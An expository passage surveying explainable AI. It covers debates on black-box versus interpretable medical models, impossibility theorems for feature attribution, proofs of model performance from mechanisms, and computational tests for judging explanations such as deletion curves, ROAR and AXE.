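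A developer only needs to settle this question for the task at hand. Rudin would rule out black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless someone demonstrates that no interpretable model can be as accurate. Taken literally, this is nearly impossible to demonstrate, because a failed attempt to build such a model may only mean that the developers should have tried harder. A workable alternative is for developers to put similar effort into both kinds of model and compare their accuracy on data from new hospitals. If the black box were still much more accurate, Rudin's objection to the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability would fail for that task. If the two were equally accurate, London's argument about missed cases would no longer favour the black box. Rudin's position is probably strongest for tables of clinical data and weakest for X-rays, since a single pixel has no medical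 meaning.

### Accurate systems that doctors do not follow

London's argument also assumes that a more accurate model leads to better care. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that it may not, because the benefit to patients depends on what doctors do with the output. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even after they have seen it perform well, especially when they find it opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good. Borrowing London's phrase, they suggest that preferring accurate black boxes may be a "lethal prejudice" too.

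Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose doctors working alone are right about 85% of films. An opaque network is right about 95%, but they follow it only half the time. A scoring sheet is right about 92%, and they follow it 90% of the time. If they are equally likely to follow correct and incorrect advice, they will be right about 90% of films with the network and 91.3% with the sheet. The network would lead to more correct readings than the sheet if doctors followed the network more than about 63% of the time.

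The argument depends on those rates, which researchers can measure. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard add that the doctors' preference matters even if it isn't rational, because developers have a reason to build something else if enough doctors refuse to use black boxes. This is a good argument about adoption, but a network doesn't become less accurate because doctors ignore it. It does become less reliable in the broad sense that includes its users.

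Buijsman makes a similar argument and cites experiments in which people ignored good advice or stopped checking it. He concedes that current explanation methods have done little to solve either problem, and infers that these methods don't really explain the systems, though he cites a few studies in which explanations tailored to the task helped. But if explanations that fail to help never count as real explanations, no experiment could refute him. He partly avoids this difficulty by treating the ability to predict outputs as a sign of understanding, so an explanation that clearly improved people's predictions but not their decisions would count against him. Wang and Yin's experiment may already be an example, if both accounts of it are right.

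### Right answers that could easily have been wrong

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that a high rate of correct outputs isn't enough for this. Someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 has a true belief and a reasonable basis for it, but she doesn't know the time, because a minute later the clock would have been wrong. On one popular account, her belief falls short of knowledge because it isn't safe. A belief is safe if it is true in all the similar situations in which the person would still hold it. Vandenburgh concludes that a trustworthy model's outputs must be safe as well as usually right.

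His example is a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is very rare, this hardly matters. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even the correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the detector could easily have given the same diagnosis to a patient with SARS.

It is hard to say which situations count as similar, because the distance between two images is a poor measure of similarity. Most of the pixels may change when a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, even though the situation is almost the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's film with an exact copy of a Covid patient's film, the two images are identical, but the situations are very different. Testers therefore have to judge which changes matter.

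Explanations can suggest changes to try. Researchers who had seen a Covid detector's heatmaps combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' films, and the detector did worse on these images. But a suspicious explanation doesn't prove that a model is unsafe, as Vandenburgh shows with a small example. Let x and y each be 0 or 1. A model has to identify x, and does so by computing

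z = x + 0.3xy

and answering 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x and y are both 1, y adds 0.3 to z, so an explanation could reasonably list y as a factor even though it is irrelevant to the question. Yet the model is never wrong, because z is 0 whenever x is 0 and at least 1 whenever x is 1.

Much of what Vandenburgh asks for, such as correct diagnoses in the hospital with SARS patients, is reliability, which stress tests can check without any explanation. If a model's outputs stayed correct under every change likely to occur at a hospital, it would be wrong to call them unsafe there. Vandenburgh also argues that people should act only on what they know. No experiment could test that principle, but doctors have reason to question it because they often have to treat patients based on a probable diagnosis.

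### Outputs that someone can check

An explanation's usefulness may depend on whether people can verify the output. If a network classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, therefore sees no ethical need to learn that the network reacted to the mole's edge. If hiring software picks one candidate as the best, nobody can verify the choice, because someone it rejected might have done better, so people need to examine the reasons. But Robbins argues that post-hoc methods can't provide them, because a model's patterns may have no description in human language, and people who can't read the patterns can't judge whether an explanation translates them correctly.

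He does accept that explanations can be useful in science. If an explanation suggests that an accurate cancer detector relies on an unexpected feature, researchers can investigate whether that feature is related to the disease. The explanation doesn't have to be perfectly faithful, because the researchers will test the idea separately.

The biopsy example covers only some of the network's mistakes. Doctors biopsy the moles it flags, but they may never check a melanoma it labels harmless. Biopsying every mole would make the network pointless, so doctors have to rely on a measured error rate for missed cancers. Robbins is also too pessimistic about checking explanations, since a tester can alter whatever a heatmap highlights, as with the blanked-out marker. His objection is more convincing when an explanation implies nothing testable in this way.

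### Reasons owed to the people affected

Some philosophers defend explanation for reasons unrelated to reliability. According to Buijsman, Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to represent their own interests and hold decision-makers to account, and Lazar argues that power over others isn't legitimate in a democracy without explanations, even if it produces the best possible outcomes.

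*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates the justification for using a model from a person's ability to contest a decision already made. Reliability is part of the justification, and experts establish it from the model's track record over many cases, whether or not the model is opaque. Contesting a decision concerns one person. In one of the paper's invented examples, a model that is 95% accurate predicts that a vegan named Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. A counterfactual explanation tells him that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much iron. He therefore has good reason to think he is among the 5% the model gets wrong, though a successful challenge would leave the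 model's accuracy at 95%.

A person may also have grounds to object to a decision even when the model predicts well. Huang and Grote discuss the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. A discrimination lawsuit alleged that an algorithm's use of personality tests led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions. Even if those tests had predicted job performance accurately, Behm could have asked whether an employer was entitled to use them. Conversely, a bank could give every applicant a clear and honest reason for its decision and still usually decide wrongly. A duty to explain can therefore exist whether or not the system is reliable, and fulfilling it doesn't show that the system is reliable.

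Whether explanations help people contest decisions is an empirical question. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and a company can choose to disclose a harmless one. A hiring model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. Ruling out every such combination for ten yes-or-no attributes would require checking 1,023 of them. If the error is an outdated figure in a mortgage application, it is easier to show the applicant her file than to explain the decision. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a case worker. If people given explanations overturned no more wrong decisions than people who had only seen their files, that would undermine the case for explanations as the means of contesting decisions,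 but not the principle that people should be able to contest them.

Contesting decisions can also improve reliability indirectly. Buijsman argues that successful challenges help developers find and correct mistakes. Any improvement would show up in the system's later error rate.

An organisation can sometimes give people reasons for its decisions without explaining the model. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI system automatically approves claims with high enough scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its advice. Every rejection therefore comes from an employee who can give the claimant reasons. The insurer still has to check whether the system approves the right claims, which it can do by reviewing approved claims without knowing how the system scored them.

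## Mathematical results on what explanations can guarantee

Both sides of the dispute over whether doctors need explanations make assumptions about what a person can infer from one. Researchers have partly answered that question mathematically for a few kinds of explanation. Some results are negative, showing that models that behave in opposite ways can receive the same explanation. Others use an understanding of a model to prove something about its performance, but so far only for very small models.

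### The same score for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines feature attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the model's output for the case minus its output at a baseline. The baseline can be a single reference input, such as an all-black image, or a set of inputs, in which case the method uses the model's average output over the set. A method is linear if, when a model adds up one function per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

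SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method. For each feature, Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the output with respect to that feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values.

A total over the whole distance from baseline to input can hide what happens at the input itself. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1, and two models with a single feature:

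f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since there is only one feature, a complete method must attribute the whole difference to it, so the feature scores 1 in both models. But f has a constant slope of +1, while g climbs to 4/3 at x = 2/3 and then falls, with a slope of −2 at x = 1. If the feature increases from 1 to 1.1, the output of f rises to 1.1 and the output of g drops to 0.77. Someone who reads the score as "more of this feature means a higher output" is therefore right about f but wrong about g. A smaller increase from 1 would also lower the output of g, because g is already falling there.

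A model can also depend on a feature that scores zero. The model x − x² outputs 0 at both the baseline (x = 0) and the input (x = 1), so its feature scores zero, but its slope at the input is −1. In the X-ray case, a score of zero for the corner of the film would not show that the network ignores the marker.

These scores are all calculated correctly. A score of 1 measures how far the output would fall if the single feature went back to its baseline value, but it doesn't measure the effect of a small change.

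The inference would be sound if the user knew that the model was monotonic in the feature, meaning that the output only rises, or only falls, as the feature increases. A positive score for an input above the baseline would then mean that a further increase couldn't lower the output. Below the baseline the signs flip. At x = −1, for example, the feature's score in f is −1, although increasing x still raises the output. If the model is linear, dividing the score by the feature's value minus its baseline value gives the exact slope. Developers can build monotonicity into some models, but users can't tell from the scores whether a model has it.

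Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They imagine a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about how a model responds when one feature changes near the input, for example that the output rises or that it falls. She has only the attribution scores to go on. Her specificity is the probability that she recognises a rising model, and her sensitivity is the probability that she recognises a falling one, each taken for the model on which she does worst. For every complete and linear method,

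specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If she recognises falling models at least 90% of the time, she recognises some rising models at most 10% of the time. She could do as well by ignoring the scores and guessing "falling" 90% of the time.

The proof works much like the example. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, because its curve can bend between the input's neighbourhood and the baseline to produce that score. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore always have the same score. This requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models be flexible enough to contain such curves, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

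Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. One is recourse, where a loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower some figure to improve her chances. The other is finding spurious features, where a tester wants to know whether the output depends on something like a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, which describe the model's behavior near the input. Gradients reliably detect whether the model responds to a sufficiently small change, but they can fail for larger ones.

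A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether real networks behave like g, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem isn't confined to contrived models. First, they showed that for simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and suitable baselines, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and compared the scores with what happened when they changed one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the researchers counted each pixel as a feature, whereas a radiologist asks about regions of a film.

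Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and the tester knows a limit on how fast the output can change. If a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would give her a better than 90% chance of detecting it, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so she can't check a whole film this way.

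### When the explainer has a stake in the outcome

Whoever supplies an explanation can manipulate it, but Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company often has no need to, because it can choose among many defensible explanations. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the best possible system, from adversarial ones, such as a bank having to explain a refusal to a customer who may contest it. The bank has no incentive to choose an explanation that helps the customer.

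The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model, and each choice can change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same decision by the same model and got markedly different scores. On a German credit-risk data set, every individual had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations under a common type of model. On a diabetes data set, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations for the two models even for a patient on whom they agreed.

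Researchers can rule out explanation methods that ignore the model, and they can score explanations for faithfulness, but Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. An examiner therefore can't show that a bank chose the wrong explanation.

In one example, they trained a breast cancer classifier to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels, from which it could learn nothing about cancer. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, although accuracy on a test set would have distinguished them immediately. The comparison consists of plots for individual patients, so it doesn't measure how often the explanations would fool people.

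Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a company's system should ignore the company's explanations and test the system's decisions directly. To check that an explanation matches the system, she has to run the system on inputs of her choice, and with that access she can look for errors or discrimination herself. This argument is convincing for explanations that the company supplies, but the examiner could still run an explanation method of her own to find out what to test. Bordt and colleagues accept that her tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as she designs them. They also consider post-hoc explanations useful in cooperative settings, which to some extent include medical diagnosis.

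### A faithful explanation of a reliable model

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a feature a model relies on may play no real part in the phenomenon being studied, even if the model is reliable, the explanation is perfectly faithful, and nobody has an interest in misleading anyone. Scientists who train models on their data often want to infer that such a feature does play a real part.

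In their notation, f is no longer a model but the phenomenon itself, treated as the true function from inputs to outcomes. The trained model is h*, and g* = E(h*) is the explanation that a method E produces from it. They write

f ← h* ← g*

where each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates. Reliability compares the outputs of h* with the outcomes of f. Faithfulness compares g* with h*. Neither comparison uses any information about how f works inside, so neither can show that the model works as the world does.

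Oh and Jin prove this by comparing two models that both match the phenomenon on every input, one by following the same steps as the phenomenon and the other by following different steps. Suppose, as a toy example, that a process lays down one block, then two, then three, up to n. One model finds the total by adding the numbers in turn, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. They agree for every n, so both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who read the formula model's explanation as an account of the process would wrongly conclude that the process involves multiplication. A colleague who did the same with the adding model would be right, but only by luck, since both would have equally good evidence of reliability and faithfulness.

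Oh and Jin argue that if developers allow only models with the right causal structure, that structure comes from the developers' own assumptions, so the explanation only repeats what they put in. Such a constraint also covers only the steps it mentions and does not determine how the model carries out each one.

A faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest a hypothesis about the phenomenon, but only with outside support, such as existing theory, evidence from systems whose structure is known, or the possibility of an experiment.

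This is mainly a problem for science. The formula model is never wrong, and Oh and Jin agree that reliability is enough for someone who only needs predictions. But their argument also undermines one case for a system's reliability. A radiologist can't infer from good test results and a faithful heatmap that the network's computation matches how the disease works, and that it will therefore keep working at hospitals where it hasn't been tested. She would need independent evidence about the disease.

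Another of Oh and Jin's cases bears more directly on reliability. Suppose that staff at every hospital that has supplied films position sick patients differently from healthy ones, a possibility Oh and Jin take from the study of shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors. A network that uses the position could then give the same answers on every available film as one that uses the lungs, even in external tests. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two networks, but the available films include no such patient. Testers would have to create the case by editing an image, or look for a ward that positions everyone the same way.

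Here a faithful explanation could add something to the test results, because it would differ between the two networks. It wouldn't show which feature belongs to the disease, but a radiologist already knows that. It is difficult, though, to get an explanation that is both faithful and able to express something as diffuse as a patient's position.

### Proving performance from a mechanism

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the model works. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had about 8,300 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On average, the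 networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

A transformer uses a calculation called attention to weigh the parts of its input. By examining the parameters, the researchers found that the networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copied the number that got the most. They wrote programs that use this explanation to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the parameters. The programs calculated this minimum as if any unexplained part of a network reduced accuracy as much as possible.

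| Basis of the proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| The network's division into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The fuller account of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. It relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the longer list of sequences built from them. Even shorter proofs gave considerably weaker guarantees, though the loss was smaller for networks that fitted the researchers' account more closely. The main obstacle was the small errors that the account didn't explain. A proof has to allow for the worst possible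 combination of these errors, and in one calculation this made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the error itself.

Such proofs can also test an explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The 120 possible rearrangements give 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues found structure that both had overlooked. They used their own explanation to prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and their method was three times faster than running every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

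Their checking program works without assuming that the explanation is correct, so a wrong explanation can lead to a low guarantee but can't make it false. A heatmap doesn't protect its user from a wrong explanation in this way.

People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, an additional network that breaks down the activity of many layers into a shared set of features. The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The difference between the real activity and the crosscoder's version of it carries over from layer to layer:

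error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 in every layer, an early error could grow about a thousandfold over ten layers. The bounds for the whole model were too loose to guarantee anything, and they were informative only within single layers of one type. This line of work has therefore produced guarantees about complete networks only for toy networks, such as the ones with 8,300 parameters.

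Even if the proofs worked for larger networks, they would be hard to apply to X-rays, because a proof of accuracy requires an exact definition of the right answer. "The largest of four numbers" is exact, but nobody can write a formula for which films show pneumonia. The developers could prove the network's accuracy on a fixed collection of labelled films, but running it on those films would already give the exact figure. A proof of its accuracy at another hospital would require a mathematical description of that hospital's films and diagnoses.

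### Guarantees about parts of the input

Some researchers aim for narrower guarantees. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that an observation about a transformer's attention on one input, such as which parts receive the most attention, can be certified to hold for every input within a bounded set of changes. This addresses the worry that an explanation of one input applies to no others, at least for inputs close to it. But the certificate concerns attention, and a network can attend to the same parts of the input and still give a wrong answer.

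A logic-based explanation lists feature values that together guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a scoring sheet gives two points for fever, one for being over 65 and one for a high blood value, and flags every patient with at least three points. "Fever and over 65" is then a logic-based explanation, because such a patient gets flagged whatever her blood test shows, and neither condition would be enough alone. Unlike LIME's formula, this statement holds for all patients, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is right. Finding these explanations is easy for a scoring sheet. For a neural network, a program has to check that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the output, which becomes impractical as networks grow.

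In *From Explainable to Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Narteni, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) connect rules to errors by looking for "safety regions", ranges of feature values in which a model can classify cases as safe without missing a dangerous one. One of their data sets came from 15 people who wore motion sensors during three hours of simulated industrial work and regularly rated their fatigue. An ordinary set of rules learned from these data detected 71% of the fatigued cases in a test. The researchers then adjusted the ranges of the two features that mattered most for fatigue, which described back rotation and wrist movement, until the safety region contained no fatigued cases. The resulting region contained only 20% of the cases without fatigue, so a system that relied on it could rarely classify a worker as rested.

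The resulting model is easy to read because it has only two features and a threshold for each. However, the search requires zero errors on the data it uses, which doesn't prove any limit on future errors. To bound missed fatigue at 1% by the 3/n rule, the researchers would have to fix the region first and then find that none of about 300 new fatigued workers fell inside it.

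## Criteria for judging explanations by computation

Few explanations come with a proof, so researchers usually score them with a program. Comparing an explanation with the model tests whether it is faithful. Comparing it with other explanations tests whether it is stable or whether two methods agree. Comparing it with what an expert expects tests whether it is plausible. Some scores only count the features an explanation mentions.

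Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only examples that looked convincing, while 58% reported a quantitative test. Only 22% ran a study with people, and about 5% ran one with experts in the relevant field. Seventy-three papers measured a single property, often plausibility.

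*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) identifies 362 publications that propose a way to score explanations without human subjects, and sorts the proposals into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups measure faithfulness directly and twelve measure plausibility. These figures count proposals, so they don't show which tests people use. Few of the tests come with a threshold for a good score.

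### Removing the features ranked highest

A faithful heatmap should highlight the parts of a film that the network's score depends on. The deletion test checks this by removing features one at a time, in the order the explanation ranks them, and recording the output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output collapses early. With y₀ for the original output and yₖ for the output after k removals, the usual summary is the area under the curve:

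area = (y₀ + y₁)/2 + (y₁ + y₂)/2 + … + (yₙ₋₁ + yₙ)/2

A smaller area is better. Take the model

f = 3a + b + 0c

with a, b and c all equal to 1, and let removing a feature mean setting it to 0. The output starts at 4. Removing a, b and c in that order gives outputs of 4, 1, 0 and 0, and an area of 3. If the output had stayed at 4 throughout, the area would have been 12. The reverse order gives 4, 4, 3 and 0, and an area of 9. A random order averages 6.

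The calculation doesn't depend on what the letters stand for. An explanation that ranks a first gets an area of 3 whether a is a lesion in the lung or the hospital's marker. Because the test rates the explanation and not the model, an explanation of a network that uses the marker can score as well as any other.

The area also depends on how the model distributes weight across features. If f = a + b + c and each feature equals 1, removing the features in any order gives outputs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a correct ranking scores no better than a random one. Nauta and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the curve with a baseline such as a random ranking. Without a baseline, an area of 50% could mean either a bad explanation or a model with many equally important features.

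Since only the order counts, scores of 3, 1 and 0 do no better in the deletion test than scores of 300, 2 and 1. Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the sizes as well. The tester reduces the features by random amounts I, uses the explanation's scores Φ to predict how far the output will fall, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = average of [I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

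Here I·Φ multiplies each feature's reduction by its score and adds the results. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the three features in the first example to decide whether to remove it. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 predict every change exactly, so their infidelity is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 have the right total but an infidelity of 0.5, and scores of 1, 3 and 0 have an infidelity of 2.

Simpler tests remove one feature, put it back and move on to the next. They can miss features that duplicate each other. If an X-ray film has the hospital's marker in two corners and the network needs only one, removing either marker doesn't change the output, so both seem irrelevant. Removing both would show that they matter, but a film divided into just twenty patches has more than a million combinations of patches to test.

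Other tests check whether the highlighted features are enough to explain a decision. Suppose the model above flags a patient when f is greater than 2. With only a left, the output is 3 and the model still flags the patient. With only a removed, the output is 1 and it doesn't. So a accounts for the decision, but for only three quarters of the output. Nauta and colleagues treat this kind of completeness as separate from correctness. A heatmap that highlights one relevant pixel may be correct but incomplete. Highlighting the whole film would make it complete, but the reader couldn't tell which parts mattered.

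The impossibility theorems still apply to explanations that pass a deletion test. For example, the score of 1 for the model 4x − 3x² in the previous section would pass, but it is misleading about the effect of small changes in x.

### Imitating the model

Some explanations are themselves models, such as a decision tree trained to imitate a network. The usual test of such a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate g gives the same output as the network f:

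fidelity = (number of cases in which g(x) = f(x)) / (number of cases)

Fidelity only compares outputs, so it differs from faithfulness despite the similar name. In the earlier example of a single hospital, a network that reads the marker and a rule that reads only the lungs each classify 95% of films correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of films (0.95² + 0.05²). Someone could therefore present the lung rule as an explanation with 90% fidelity, even though the network never uses the lungs. At the other hospitals, where the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis, the agreement would drop to 50%.

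Some researchers compare the surrogate's accuracy with the network's instead. Nauta and colleagues object that this doesn't show whether the two models make the same mistakes. In the example, both are 95% accurate, but they disagree on almost one film in ten.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned at all. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys the network's ability to classify. They then measured how similar each new heatmap was to the original:

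similarity(E(f, x), E(f_random, x))

where E is the explanation method. A faithful method should give a very different map for the ruined network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals at each layer, gave nearly the same map even after the researchers had randomised much of the network, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any training. An outline of the lungs is close to what a radiologist hopes to see, so she could easily take it for evidence that the network examines them.

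In another version of the test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. A large network can memorise the shuffled labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images. Its explanations should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the real labels. For some methods they did not, much as in Bordt and colleagues' breast cancer example.

The randomisation test can only rule out bad methods. A method that produced random noise would pass, because the noise would be different each time. Nauta and colleagues therefore call a change in the explanation necessary but not sufficient for correctness. They suggest randomising several times in case two maps are similar by chance.

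### Inputs unlike any real data

As with the blanked-out marker, greying out a patch of the film may lower the network's score because the altered film looks strange, not because the patch mattered. This is the most common objection to deletion tests, and it applies equally to explanation methods that alter inputs, such as LIME. Some researchers instead fill the gap with realistic content from real images or a generative network, but the result then depends on what they fill it with. If the generative network has learned that most films have a marker in the corner, it may put the marker back.

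In *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, Hooker and colleagues (2018) tried another solution, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They used an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image by importance, replaced the highest-ranked share with an uninformative value in both the training and the test images, and trained a new network from scratch. Because the new network has been trained on images with pixels replaced, a fall in its accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information. On several large collections of photographs, many popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only some methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of an image did clearly better.

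ROAR trains a new network on the altered images so that they are no longer strange to it. But as Nauta and colleagues point out, the test then no longer shows whether the explanation is correct for the original network. Suppose the original network uses only the marker, and a faithful heatmap highlights only the marker. The tester removes the marker from every film and trains a new network, which learns to use the lungs and is again 95% accurate. Because accuracy has not dropped, the heatmap gets a poor ROAR score, as if it had highlighted nothing important. A poor score can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the data contain a second way to get the answer. The shape of the gaps can also reveal the answer, for example if the removed pixels trace the outline of an object.

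Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid altered inputs altogether. Their test, called AXE, works on tables of data and scores feature attributions by how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output. For each case, the program

1. takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest,
2. finds the k cases in the data that are most similar in those features alone,
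3. predicts the model's output for the case from its outputs for those neighbours.

The score is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the model's real output. Suppose a model answers 1 whenever a feature X₁ is positive and ignores another feature, X₂. For a case well inside the positive range, cases with similar X₁ values all get the same answer, so an explanation that names X₁ scores about 1. Cases with similar X₂ values get an even mixture of answers, so an explanation that names X₂ scores about 0.5.

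Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that other researchers had designed to deceive. These models discriminate by basing decisions about credit or crime on a protected attribute such as sex or race, but switch to a harmless feature when they detect the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP uses. Rawal and colleagues wrote two or three sets of explanations for each model, one of which correctly named the protected attribute. AXE rated that set above the misleading ones in all ten comparisons. An older test, which measures how much the output moves when the top-ranked feature changes, failed to do so in three. Another older test, which measures how little the output moves when the other features change, failed in seven. In one of the credit models, AXE gave the truthful explanations 1.00 and the false ones 0.68, while the first older test gave them 0.03 and 0.15.

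The comparison is a fair test of resistance to this trick, but it favours AXE because the deceptive models behave differently only on artificial inputs, which AXE never uses. AXE has a different weakness. It rewards features that predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose a table has one column for the marker and another for signs of lung disease, and the two usually agree. For the network that reads only the marker, an explanation that named the lungs would still score about 0.9. If the columns always agreed, the true and false explanations would get the same score. Someone who wants to know what will happen at a hospital without markers needs to know which feature the network uses, and only altered or unusual films can show that.

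### Explanations that look right

Plausibility tests compare the explanation with what people expect. The usual measure for heatmaps is the overlap with a region that an expert has outlined:

overlap = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

If a radiologist outlines 100 patches of diseased lung and the heatmap highlights 100 patches, 60 of which the radiologist also outlined, the overlap is 60 out of the 140 patches marked by either, or about 0.43. A perfectly faithful heatmap of the marker-reading network would score 0. If the developers then adjusted the explanation method to raise the overlap, they would make the heatmap less faithful and hide the network's fault.

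Low overlap can come from a bad explanation or a bad model, and both may be bad even when overlap is high. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of heatmaps that an observer could interpret either way. The table shows what an evaluator would typically see in each case, where a sound model relies on signs of disease and an unsound one relies on the marker.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
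|---|---|---|
| Sound model | Heatmap on the lungs; good deletion score; accuracy holds at a second hospital | Heatmap on the corner or another irrelevant area; poor deletion score; accuracy holds |
| Unsound model | Heatmap on the marker; good deletion score; accuracy falls | Heatmap on the lungs; poor deletion score; accuracy falls |

An evaluator who looks only at the heatmaps can't distinguish the best case from the worst, because both show the lungs. She also can't tell whether a heatmap that highlights the corner correctly describes a bad network or misrepresents a good one. She needs the deletion score to tell the columns apart and the test at the second hospital to tell the rows apart. An unfaithful heatmap of a good network can also happen to look right, which leads her to the correct conclusion without good evidence for it.

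Researchers can separate the two questions by choosing a model or data set with a known answer. They can explain a simple formula such as f = 3a + b + 0c as though it were a black box, and check the explanation's scores against the real weights. They can also build artificial data in which only one feature can give the right answer. Nauta and colleagues describe artificial flower images in which only the colour distinguishes the classes, so a faithful heatmap should highlight the coloured part. Comparisons of this general kind, with real or artificial annotations, are the largest of the 41 groups in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, with 119 publications. The flower test works only if the model has learned the colour, so Nauta and colleagues advise researchers to report the model's accuracy as well. A model that fails at the task probably hasn't learned the intended rule.

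Accuracy appears in their list of criteria for explanations for another reason. When a model is its own explanation, as a scoring sheet is, its fidelity is always 100%, so researchers who introduce such models report accuracy instead, and the review records this under completeness. Nauta and colleagues exclude accuracy when the explanation and the model are separate, because the network's accuracy then doesn't measure the explanation. Raising a network's accuracy from 90% to 95%, for example, doesn't make its heatmaps more faithful. This distinction is easy to lose when someone copies the criterion into a checklist.

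### Short explanations

Since long explanations are hard to use, many researchers also measure size. They count the features in an attribution, the conditions in a rule or the steps in a decision tree. Others measure how concentrated the scores are by their entropy. If the scores are positive and p₁ to pₙ are their shares of the total,

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

which is 0 when one feature has the whole score and largest when all features share it equally.

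A short explanation is easier to read, but its length doesn't show whether it is true or whether the model is sound. A model that relies on a shortcut can even have a shorter explanation than a sound model. A complete explanation of the network that reads the marker needs to highlight only the corner, while pneumonia can affect large parts of both lungs. Anyone who chose the network with the smaller explanation would wrongly choose the one that reads the marker.

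### Stability and the Explanation Reliability Index

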